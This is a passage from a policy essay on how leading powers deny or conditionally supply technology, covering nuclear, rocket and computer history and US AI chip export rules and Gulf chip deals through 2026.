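The engine itself was poorly suited to missiles. Liquid hydrogen boils away, so a missile that used it could not stand ready to fire, and no country has fielded one. The technology transfer could still have taught Indian engineers skills useful in missile work, and American officials doubted that India only wanted to launch satellites.

In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. The Clinton administration then threatened Russia, which had inherited the contract, with further sanctions and offered it access to the commercial launch market and a part in the planned space station. India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993) reports that Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, told parliament that American goodwill would be worth about $600 million, against $350 million from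 India, and that cancelling would also remove a future competitor in satellite launches. In July 1993 Russia withdrew the technology transfer, though according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* it remained willing to sell finished engines.

Under the renegotiated deal, India received four working engines and two mock-ups, with an option on three more for $9 million, according to Swarajya's *Chandrayaan-3*. India took up the option. The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reports that the government also set aside 3.35 billion rupees ($108 million) for an Indian engine, which a minister promised would be tested by the end of 1998.

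The GSLV first flew in April 2001, with a Russian engine. The Indian engine failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded on 5 January 2014, when it burned for 720 seconds and put a satellite of nearly two tonnes into orbit, as SpaceNews reported. India therefore got its own engine about fifteen years later than planned, but it already had a working, if unreliable, rocket with Russian engines. By the official count in Deccan Herald's *GSLV chronology* (2014), four of the six flights with Russian engines succeeded.

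American denial only partly explains the delay. In 1983, an ISRO team recommended developing an engine in India. According to The Hindu, the agency then spent years undecided between building and buying, while American, Japanese and French suppliers either refused or asked exorbitant prices. The engine was also hard to build, and even with a Russian design to work from, Indian engineers needed two decades after the cancellation.

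Davis (2014) reported that the GSLV could carry about 2.5 tonnes to the transfer orbit used by communications satellites, double the capacity of India's older rocket. Many commercial satellites weighed more than that by 2014, and India continued to pay a European company to launch its own heaviest satellites. But the experience helped ISRO build a larger engine for the rocket that sent a lander to the Moon in 2023. According to Telangana Today (2026), ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, thanks the countries that refused the technology and says India has three cryogenic systems, but he doesn't mention the harm done by the delay. ISRO has also worked for years on an engine that burns kerosene with liquid oxygen, and since it isn't ready, India may turn to Russia again, according to The Week's *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO’s semi‑cryogenic rocket engines* (2026).

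### Computers for France and India

In 1964 the American company Control Data introduced the CDC 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. France's atomic energy commission wanted one for hydrogen bomb calculations. The US government refused an export licence in the mid-1960s because it opposed the French nuclear force and had just signed a treaty that banned it from assisting other countries' atmospheric tests. It later allowed sales for civilian work after France gave assurances about how the computers would be used.

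The refusal probably did little to hinder the French bomb programme. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, and its main obstacle had been the physics rather than computing, as its scientists only worked out the right design in 1967. China developed its hydrogen bomb using home-built computers far slower than the CDC 6600 and tested it in June 1967.

The political effect was greater. General Electric had bought control of Bull, the largest French computer maker, in 1964, and the refused licence seemed to confirm that France was too dependent on the United States. In July 1966 President de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a programme of subsidies, government orders and research. The state merged smaller firms into a national champion, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), which began by building American designs under licence. CII developed respectable mid-sized computers,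 but it never made a rival to the CDC 6600 and relied on public-sector customers. In 1975 the government decided to merge it with Honeywell-Bull, Bull's American-controlled successor. French weapons scientists kept buying American supercomputers. The plan's most durable product was a research institute, now called Inria. Louis Pouzin's team there built a network in the early 1970s whose method of sending data influenced the design of the internet.

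In the mid-1980s, India asked for a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that Indian scientists would also use it to design nuclear weapons, so they refused the model India wanted and approved a smaller one, the Cray X-MP/14, with restrictions on its use. It arrived in 1988. That year the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it about three years and 300 million rupees to build a supercomputer.

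The centre's engineers met the deadline by linking many ordinary processors instead of making a few very fast ones. Their PARAM 8000 appeared in 1991, and its largest version had a peak speed of about a billion calculations a second, higher than that of the Cray that India had been refused. The processors came from the British company Inmos, and no export control stopped India from buying them. In practice such machines ran well below peak speed, and programmers had to rewrite their software for them, so the weather service kept its Cray for forecasting. Within three years of its start, the project gave Indian universities and laboratories an affordable machine and left India with engineers who could build the next one. India also sold a few of the machines abroad.

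### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) lists the 18 allies in the top tier, including Britain, Japan and Germany. These allies could buy the chips largely freely. The middle tier contained more than 100 countries, including India, Israel, Brazil and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Countries in the bottom tier, which were Macau and those under an American arms embargo, could not buy the chips at all.

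Each middle-tier country faced a cap of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which an agreement with Washington could double, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. BIS expressed the cap in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

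Poland, a member of both NATO and the European Union, was in the middle tier. Its cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, which comes to:

- 790 million ÷ 16,000, or about 49,000 H100s
- 790 million ÷ 36,000, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s

The American company xAI put 100,000 H100s into a single site in 2024, twice Poland's allowance for three years. If one Polish project had run the whole quota at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, it could have trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. The cap thus allowed Poland to train one large model, but not to match the growth in computing power that followed.

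Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap, and companies that met American security standards could apply for much larger quotas. A Polish university or ministry could therefore still have bought a modest cluster, but a Polish firm that wanted to compete on scale would have needed US government approval.

The rule controlled the unpublished weights (a model's learned parameters) of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It did not restrict the use of these models through an API, whereas the June 2026 directive to Anthropic cut off such use.

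On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chipmakers and some American allies had objected to it. The announcement coincided with President Trump's trip to the Gulf, where American companies were seeking AI deals.

Supporters of a worldwide cap argued that Chinese companies could otherwise get computing power through third countries. There was some evidence for this. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become top-ten importers of AI chips, partly because companies built data centres there and rented the computing power to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But the cap was poorly targeted, because it treated Poland like Malaysia when the problem was concentrated in a few countries.

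### Chip licensing at the end of 2026

After the November 2026 rule, a non-leading state's access to chips depends on its location, who owns the buyer and who uses the chips.

| Destination | Licence needed for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Countries under US arms embargo (22, including China, Russia and Haiti) and Macau | Yes, and also for companies with headquarters there, wherever they operate |
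| Other countries on older lists, including Kazakhstan and much of the Middle East | Yes, for any buyer |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, with approval presumed; none for certain pre-approved companies |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, since 19 November 2026, unless the buyer is American-owned |
| Most others, including Britain, Japan, Poland, India and Kenya | No, unless the buyer or the users fall under another rule |

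Destination licences now cover about 45 countries, up from about 40, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). No national cap applies. The chip controls use the embargo list unchanged, and it includes several poor states, such as Haiti and the Central African Republic, that have no part in the competition between the leaders.

The limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies applies to data centres everywhere. A supplier needs a licence if a centre will give companies from the embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts this to about 750 H100s, which is 1.5 per cent of Poland's former cap. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over linked sites. If a data centre cannot or will not identify its customers, the supplier must assume it needs a licence. Centres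 that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain one.

BIS also maintains that selling chips for use by Chinese companies through foreign data centres could already break a 2023 rule. It advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable". A Malaysian operator that thought its contracts were lawful could still face an investigation over them.

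Governments have an interest in cooperating because BIS will consider a country's own export controls when it decides on licences, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The rule itself, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the American system. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Singapore's government replied that it did not condone companies using their link with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the measure with Washington. One Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, had recently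 been accused of passing Nvidia chips to China, which it denies.

The restrictions most affect states that want to own their computing power. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects them to affect telecoms firms, research institutes and sovereign AI projects more than customers who rent from an American cloud company. He also predicts delays of months for new projects, since lenders wait when a borrower can't name a delivery date. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* reports that Indonesia's government is asking its companies about the likely damage, and that analysts there expect investors to postpone decisions. The restrictions can also affect chip designers. Israel is outside the groups of countries whose designers can qualify as "authorized", so factories abroad may need a licence before they ship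 a new Israeli design, according to Holland & Knight.

### When denial delays, stops or creates a rival

Denial usually only delays a state that has engineers, money and a strong reason to continue. India still finished the reactor, the rocket engine and the computer. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp reviewed uranium centrifuge development in twenty countries. He found that most successful programmes had needed neither foreign help nor controlled imports, and concluded that export controls were a weak barrier to the bomb. Pakistan is a partial exception. It built its enrichment plant from a stolen European design with parts from European firms, so stricter licensing in the 1970s would probably have slowed it.

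Restrictions can stop a programme when the state depends on foreign parts and has other reasons to give up. In the 1980s Argentina developed a ballistic missile, the Condor II, with Egyptian and Iraqi money and European suppliers. The countries in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) tightened their export controls, and Argentina's partners withdrew. Argentina cancelled the missile in the early 1990s, during an economic crisis and under a new president, Carlos Menem, who wanted good relations with Washington. Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) finds that the regime helped to end or slow such programmes but did not stop states with stronger security motives, such as North Korea and Iran.

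How long a control lasts depends partly on how common the item is. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, in *Building on the Basics* (1995), argued that computer controls work only above the performance a buyer can reach with widely available parts. PARAM is an example, because ordinary processors improved until a few dozen or a few hundred could do work that once needed a Cray. A few hundred AI chips are also easy to smuggle, but fifty thousand need a large building and a power supply to match, so controls on training large models should hold better than controls on individual chips.

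A refusal to sell creates a competitor only if the excluded buyers form a market large enough to support one. In 1999 the United States began to regulate exports of commercial satellites as weapons exports. A European manufacturer responded by building satellites without controlled American parts, so that it could sell them to Chinese operators and launch them on Chinese rockets. American makers lost market share over the following years, although a slump in telecoms also hurt them. Congress relaxed the controls in 2012. France had a smaller market and a weaker starting position in 1966, and the French computer maker CII never became a serious threat to IBM.

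China is the only country shut out of the best AI chips whose market is large enough to sustain a domestic supplier, Huawei. Huawei's output is now a few per cent of Nvidia's, but if it grows, other states could eventually buy from Huawei too. Southeast Asian governments have no comparable option of their own. They can seek American licences, rent from American cloud companies, or buy Chinese chips and risk American penalties.

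## Supplying technology on conditions

A leading power can influence other states by selling them technology as well as by withholding it. The buyer of a reactor needs fuel and spare parts for decades, and the buyer of missiles or AI chips needs servicing, software and replacements. The supplier can set conditions at the first sale and add new ones whenever the buyer needs more. In return, the buyer gets the technology sooner and more cheaply than by developing it, and sometimes learns to build it too.

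### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to a common stock for peaceful use. Little came of the stock, but the United States began to offer reactors, fuel and training directly. It wanted to win friends ahead of the Soviet Union, find customers for American reactor makers and influence what other states built. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed such help to any state that signed a cooperation agreement, known as a "123 agreement" after the section of the Act that governs it. Turkey signed the first in 1955, and several dozen states followed. The Soviet Union made similar offers to its allies. It later sold them power reactors and usually took back the spent fuel, which left them no plutonium to extract.

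Buyers of American nuclear technology promised to use it only for peaceful purposes and to admit inspectors, at first American ones and later those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agreements also came to include consent rights, which require the buyer to get Washington's permission before it enriches American uranium further, passes it to another country, or reprocesses it (extracts the plutonium from spent fuel). The same applies to uranium from elsewhere once the buyer has used it in an American reactor.

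In 1977 Japan was ready to open a reprocessing plant at Tokai, which it had built with French help. Most of its spent fuel was of American origin, and the Carter administration, alarmed by India's 1974 nuclear test, at first withheld consent. After months of talks it let Japan reprocess 99 tonnes over two years. A new agreement in 1988 gave Japan advance consent for thirty years. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted much stricter terms, giving up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory.

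India's Tarapur power station shows that conditions can also change after the sale. An American company built it, and under a 1963 agreement the United States promised to supply its fuel for thirty years. The agreement required inspection of that plant only. In 1978 Congress passed a law that barred nuclear exports to states without nuclear-weapon status unless they opened all their nuclear plants to inspection. India refused, and the American fuel supply broke down. Tarapur kept running because France agreed in 1982 to take over the supply and Washington accepted the arrangement.

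Scholars disagree about whether conditional supply kept states from building bombs. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes have rarely led to weapons, partly because they attract outside attention and give a state more to lose from sanctions. Both can be right, since training and reactors made a bomb easier to build, while dependence on foreign fuel made the attempt riskier.

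### Skybolt, Nassau and Polaris

By 1960 Britain had its own hydrogen bombs, but Soviet air defences were becoming a threat to the bombers that would deliver them. Its planned land-based missile, Blue Streak, was expensive and vulnerable to a surprise attack. In March 1960 Eisenhower agreed to sell Macmillan Skybolt, an American missile that bombers could launch from about 1,800 kilometres away. The United States would pay to develop it, and Britain would pay only for the missiles it bought. Macmillan let American missile submarines use a base at Holy Loch in Scotland, and in April his government cancelled Blue Streak.

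Skybolt's early test flights failed and its costs rose. President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided in late 1962 that the United States didn't need it, since it already had Minuteman missiles on land and Polaris missiles in submarines. Britain had no alternative to Skybolt. Many in London suspected that the US government wanted to end the British nuclear force, because McNamara had publicly criticised small national forces that June.

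Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau from 18 to 21 December 1962. Kennedy offered to continue Skybolt if Britain paid half of the remaining cost, but Macmillan asked for Polaris instead. Some American officials opposed the sale because it would favour Britain over other European allies. Macmillan warned that a refusal could bring down his government and damage the alliance, and Kennedy agreed. Britain would buy the missiles and build its own submarines and warheads. It would assign the force to NATO, except when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Under the sales agreement of April 1963, Britain paid a surcharge of 5 per cent towards development. The first submarine went on patrol in 1968.

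Britain got a better weapon than the one it had lost, at a low price. Its bargaining power came from its value as an ally and from Kennedy's reluctance to see Macmillan fall, advantages a less important customer could not have counted on. Kennedy offered France a similar deal, but de Gaulle rejected it in January 1963. France developed its own submarine missiles and sent its first missile submarine on patrol in 1972.

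The British prime minister can order a nuclear launch without American permission or an American code, and this did not change when Britain replaced Polaris with another American missile, Trident, in the 1990s. But Britain draws its Trident missiles from a stock that it shares with the US Navy, and American staff service them at Kings Bay in Georgia. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent inquiry by former British ministers and officials, estimated that the force would probably last months rather than years if the United States ended all cooperation. Because a submarine already at sea could still fire, the United States has little leverage in a sudden crisis, but its leverage would be strong in a long dispute.

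### South Korea's reactors

South Korea's first nuclear power plant, Kori 1, opened in 1978. The American company Westinghouse built it under a turnkey contract, in which the supplier delivers a finished plant and the customer has little part in the design. For the next group of reactors, Korean companies managed construction and bought the main parts from American and French suppliers. In 1987 they ordered two reactors from Combustion Engineering, another American company, which agreed to hand over its design methods and train Korean engineers. Combustion Engineering had few orders at home after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so Korea could get better terms than an earlier buyer would have.

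Korean engineers developed the design into a standard domestic reactor and then into a larger one, the APR1400. In December 2009 a consortium led by Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) won a contract of about $20 billion to build four APR1400s in the UAE, beating French and American-Japanese competitors. South Korea was now exporting its own reactors, about thirty years after buying a finished one. The first of the four began commercial operation in 2021 and the last in 2024.

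Westinghouse still had a claim on the technology because it had acquired Combustion Engineering's nuclear business in 2000. KEPCO included Westinghouse as a supplier for the UAE plants. When KEPCO's subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) sought customers in Europe, Westinghouse sued in an American court in October 2022, arguing that the Korean reactors contained its technology and needed US export approval. The court dismissed the case in 2023 because only the US government could enforce the export rules, but arbitration continued, and Westinghouse kept objecting to a Korean bid in the Czech Republic.

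The companies settled in January 2025 and kept the terms confidential. That August, South Korean newspapers reported that the deal ran for 50 years and required the Korean side to pay about $175 million in licence fees, and buy about $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse, for each reactor it exported. The Czech government had signed a contract in June for two Korean reactors at roughly $19 billion, so on these figures Westinghouse's share would be about 9 per cent. The newspapers also reported that the settlement reserved North America and most of Europe for Westinghouse. KHNP's withdrawal from several European competitions, including Poland's, is consistent with that report. South Korea built an export industry by learning from imported reactor technology, but the original supplier can still limit where it sells its reactors.

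The United States also retains its consent rights. For decades, South Korea has sought permission to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. A new agreement in 2015 allowed some research and set up a process for discussing enrichment. The United States did not declare its support for a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea until November 2025.

### Limits on South Korean missiles

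In 1978 South Korea tested a ballistic missile that its engineers had developed from an American anti-aircraft missile, the Nike Hercules. The next year, in return for American missile technology, South Korea agreed not to build ballistic missiles with a range above 180 kilometres. That range was enough to reach Pyongyang from near the border but not most of the rest of North Korea.

As North Korea's missiles improved, Washington relaxed its range limit on South Korean missiles to 300 kilometres in 2001 and 800 in 2012, and lifted the cap on warhead weight in 2017. The guidelines ended in May 2021, after 42 years. Until 2020 they had also restricted solid-fuel space rockets, although South Korea wanted to launch satellites. South Korea used liquid fuel instead, and its first successful orbital launch in 2013 had a Russian first stage. The United States also set conditions on its European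 allies' civilian space projects. In the 1970s it launched the Franco-German Symphonie communications satellites only on terms that ruled out commercial service.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. According to the call for proposals from the department's International Trade Administration, the programme aims to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries. Consortia of companies had to offer a package that covered every layer, from chips and data to models, security and applications.

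The American AI exports program started slowly, with delays and some confusion, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). Companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia and renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Only 19 companies lead the 33 groups, The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports, and selection brings government support rather than a contract. The chosen packages get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, and American diplomats will present them to foreign buyers, according to Stan's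 *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

A ministry that bought every layer from one consortium would find it hard to replace any single part later, which gives the programme more potential for influence than ordinary sales. But since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support for single deals covering only some layers, which suits buyers who want to mix suppliers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft but risks approving deals that companies would have made anyway. It is too early to tell which it will do, since the first packages are only now reaching buyers.

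### Chip agreements with the Gulf states

The Gulf states have money, land and cheap energy but need American permission to buy advanced chips. When Trump visited in May 2025, the UAE and the United States agreed on a partnership that could bring the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Commerce Department did not approve the first large sales until that November, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The UAE had received its first batch by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

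| Approval | Buyers | Chips | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) and Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or the equivalent, for each | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies | No licence needed | General rules on end use |
| July 2026 | G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Must then be US companies or apply again |
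| November 2026 | Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028, two-thirds for data centres run by US companies | Checks on customers and on physical and remote access |

G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, began making concessions earlier, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). The company removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. By February 2026 it had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its chips. A US official said the system might spread to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

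The July 2026 rule removed most of the remaining barriers. It placed the UAE in the same export control group as close American allies and listed eight US companies that could import chips into the country without a licence. But *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) also requires G42 and Core42 to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Export control experts quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a clause and didn't know whether incorporating in an American state would be enough or Americans would have to own most of the shares. In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war*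 (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring.

American ownership of G42 would be a far more demanding condition than the inspections and consent rights in the nuclear agreements. The UAE gave up enrichment in 2009 but still owns its reactors. If G42 became American, the UAE would have its data centres and their services but lose control of the company it had built to become an AI power.

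The UAE also got a lot. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that the security conditions on earlier shipments were part of the licences, so they lapsed when the licence requirement did. Its analysts think Washington gained little in return beyond the reported promise about G42's ownership, and they see no visible concession on the UAE's relations with China. The US government, however, cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran and, according to The Jerusalem Post, a commitment to match what it builds at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, is more hopeful, suggesting that the Gulf deals could become models for other partnerships if they include security and accountability.

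According to Just Security, a later US administration could reverse the chip approvals, and political scrutiny of them is likely to continue. A company linked to G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, bought 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency venture shortly before Trump returned to office, and Democrats in Congress have asked whether this influenced the approvals. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the suggestion, and there has been no finding of improper conduct.

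Qatar's agreement is simpler. It reserves 100,000 of the 300,000 chips for QAI, the national AI company, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). QAI alone can buy about twice as many chips as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country, and probably faster ones. American companies will still run most of the computing power in Qatar.

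Hosting American data centres has also brought military risk. Iranian drones and missiles hit Amazon's facilities in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026. EnterpriseAM reports that in September Amazon told customers it could not restore data stored only in one of its Emirati zones.

### Conditions that companies set

AI developers also choose their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they sell, and neither list includes China or Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic excluded companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. Developers also sort permitted customers into tiers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign hospital or water company may therefore need approval from both an American developer and the US government to use the strongest model for finding flaws in its software.

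Ordinary subscriptions and API contracts offer customers little protection. Leicht notes in *Import Imperatives* that developers regularly change their prices and the models they offer, and that customers can rarely enforce particular terms. Some governments have signed wider agreements with developers, such as those in OpenAI's Stargate programme, but Leicht finds most of these too limited to supply a whole economy.

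### The case for importing AI

Leicht argues that middle powers need frontier AI and cannot build it, so they should import it on good terms. With weaker systems, companies would lose business to foreign rivals, officials would struggle with floods of AI-generated filings, and armies and hospitals would face attackers with better tools. He also warns against national champions that claim to be approaching the frontier, because governments may protect them by pushing inferior products on ministries and businesses. He would support such companies only modestly and keep them as a reserve. Leicht has an interest in AI exports, having co-written a proposal for how the United States could promote them, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation.

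The Foundation for American Innovation's paper on middle powers, *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), contends that these states can still compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. The harder work would be reforming public services and supporting people whose income moves to the countries where companies build AI. South Korea's experience with reactors supports part of this argument, since the country imported them first and still became a producer. But Combustion Engineering sold its design knowledge along with the reactors, whereas a customer of a hosted AI model receives only its answers.

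Leicht separates the risks of importing by severity and proposes a remedy for each:

- **Higher prices or worse service.** Buyers should be able to switch models, so they should own the software that connects models to their systems and avoid data centres tied to one developer.
- **Reduced supply.** An exporter short of computing power may serve its own customers first. Since nobody can stockpile AI services, buyers should contract with data centres in several countries.
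- **A complete cut-off.** Buyers should run the most sensitive uses in secure domestic data centres and keep a weaker model, such as one from France's Mistral, as a shared fallback among allies.

Leicht thinks a cut-off is unlikely because it would destroy the exporter's credibility for years. The June 2026 directive amounted to a short cut-off, and the prospect of lost trust did not prevent it. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a workshop held that month, reports that other countries mainly saw the directive as proof that the United States had a "kill switch". It also concludes that assurances count for little without trust, and that countries with nothing Washington wants may have no way to hold it to a bargain.

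A contract with a developer cannot solve this problem either, because the US government can override it, as it did in June. A government-to-government agreement is stronger, but Tarapur was covered by one, and Congress changed the conditions fifteen years later. New terms can also apply to equipment that buyers already own. A data centre that exceeds the November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies may need American authorisation for chips installed earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

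The harm from a change of terms depends on how long the buyer can continue without the supplier. A power reactor usually runs for one to two years between refuellings, and the Trident Commission estimated that Britain's missiles would last some months without American support. Installed AI chips keep working for years, though they fall behind newer ones. A hosted model can stop within hours. Buyers therefore have the most reason to bargain over hosted models, where they now have the weakest terms. Chatham House recommends that states that align with a leader obtain written conditions for any suspension and keep enough technical staff to run and replace foreign systems. Neither measure would have prevented the interruption in June, but a ministry with the staff and a tested fallback could have switched to another model the same day.

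## Pressure through alliances, sanctions and force

Refusing to sell a plant, or attaching conditions to the sale, does little to stop a state that can build one itself. Leading powers have threatened such states with economic sanctions or the withdrawal of military protection, and have considered or used force against those that were enemies.

A security guarantee is a leading state's promise to defend another state, in the nuclear case with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States has given one to its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea, and gave one to Taiwan until 1980. Many of these allies considered building a bomb anyway. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered it since 1945. More than half of them were on the American side, and only three, China, North Korea and Romania, were Soviet allies.

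### Two accounts of why allies gave up the bomb

Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a promise of protection is not enough to stop a threatened ally from building a bomb, because the ally can never be sure the promise will last. The leader must also threaten to abandon the ally if it builds a bomb, and assure it of continued protection if it stops. The threat works best on allies that depend heavily on the leader's army. Miller (2016) points out in *Article Review 50* that Gerzhoy's argument explains why 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, including some that hosted American troops and warheads.

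Lanoszka doubts that threats of abandonment were so effective. He asks how threatening to abandon an ally could stop it from wanting a bomb if fear of abandonment is why it wants one. In his account, allies judge a guarantee mainly by the number of American soldiers on their territory, and large unilateral withdrawals push them towards nuclear weapons. Once an ally has started a nuclear programme, the United States' best tool is the ally's economic and technological dependence on it. Preventing a programme is therefore easier than ending one, and some programmes ended for reasons that had little to do with the United States.

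A survey of 110 foreign policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries in 2023 and 2024 gives some support to both. Average support for a national nuclear weapon was 1.9 on a five-point scale. It rose to 2.35 if the United States abandoned the country outright, and to 2.18 if Washington threatened to do so unless the country spent more on defence. The conditional threat thus increased support less than abandonment did, as Gerzhoy would expect, but still increased it. However, answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, and the questions concerned demands for military spending rather than for nuclear restraint.

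### West Germany, 1954 to 1969

In October 1954 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to make nuclear weapons on German soil. The promise helped his country join NATO, and it did not rule out making them elsewhere with partners. In July 1956 American newspapers reported a plan by Admiral Arthur Radford, the top American military officer, to cut US forces by 800,000. Adenauer told his ministers that West Germany needed nuclear weapons, and in 1957 and 1958 his government agreed with France and Italy to develop them jointly. De Gaulle ended the project when he returned to power in 1958.

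This sequence fits Lanoszka's account, since the prospect of American withdrawal came before the search for a bomb and a French decision ended the joint project. Gerzhoy's account fits the next decade better. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in West Germany and trained German units to fire warheads that stayed in American hands, but Bonn still wanted more. When Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle in January 1963, American officials warned that US troops might leave if West Germany sided with France against NATO. The West German parliament then added a preamble to the treaty that reaffirmed the NATO alliance.

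Washington also offered a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships with Polaris missiles and crews from several NATO countries. President Johnson let the plan drop in the mid-1960s, and Miller notes that West German leaders again took an interest in nuclear weapons. This suggests that troops alone did not reassure them and they also wanted a share in control. NATO then set up a Nuclear Planning Group, where West German ministers could discuss how the alliance would use its weapons.

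West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor. His predecessors had faced the same American pressure but delayed, partly because leading Christian Democrats strongly opposed the treaty. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and signing helped him achieve this. American threats and assurances limited what any West German government could do, but they don't explain the timing. West Germany kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, which gave it a degree of nuclear latency.

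### South Korea and the French plant

In 1970 the United States told South Korea that it would withdraw one of the two US army divisions stationed there, about 20,000 soldiers. President Park Chung-hee objected, but the division left in 1971, and he started a secret nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards. His government negotiated with a French company for a plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel, and with Canada for a research reactor.

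After India's nuclear test in 1974, American officials looked more closely at what South Korea was buying. They urged France and Canada not to complete the sales, and warned Seoul that it could lose American loans for its second power reactor and put the whole security relationship at risk. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and cancelled its purchase of the French plant in January 1976.

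South Korea's cancellation of its reprocessing plant contract is the best-known success of American coercion, and it involved both disputed mechanisms. Park depended on the American army, as Gerzhoy's argument requires, and on foreign loans, reactors and suppliers, which Lanoszka considers the more useful source of leverage. Lanoszka adds that South Korea was an easy target because its programme was at an early stage. A state that still has to buy a reprocessing plant can lose access to one if a single contract is cancelled.

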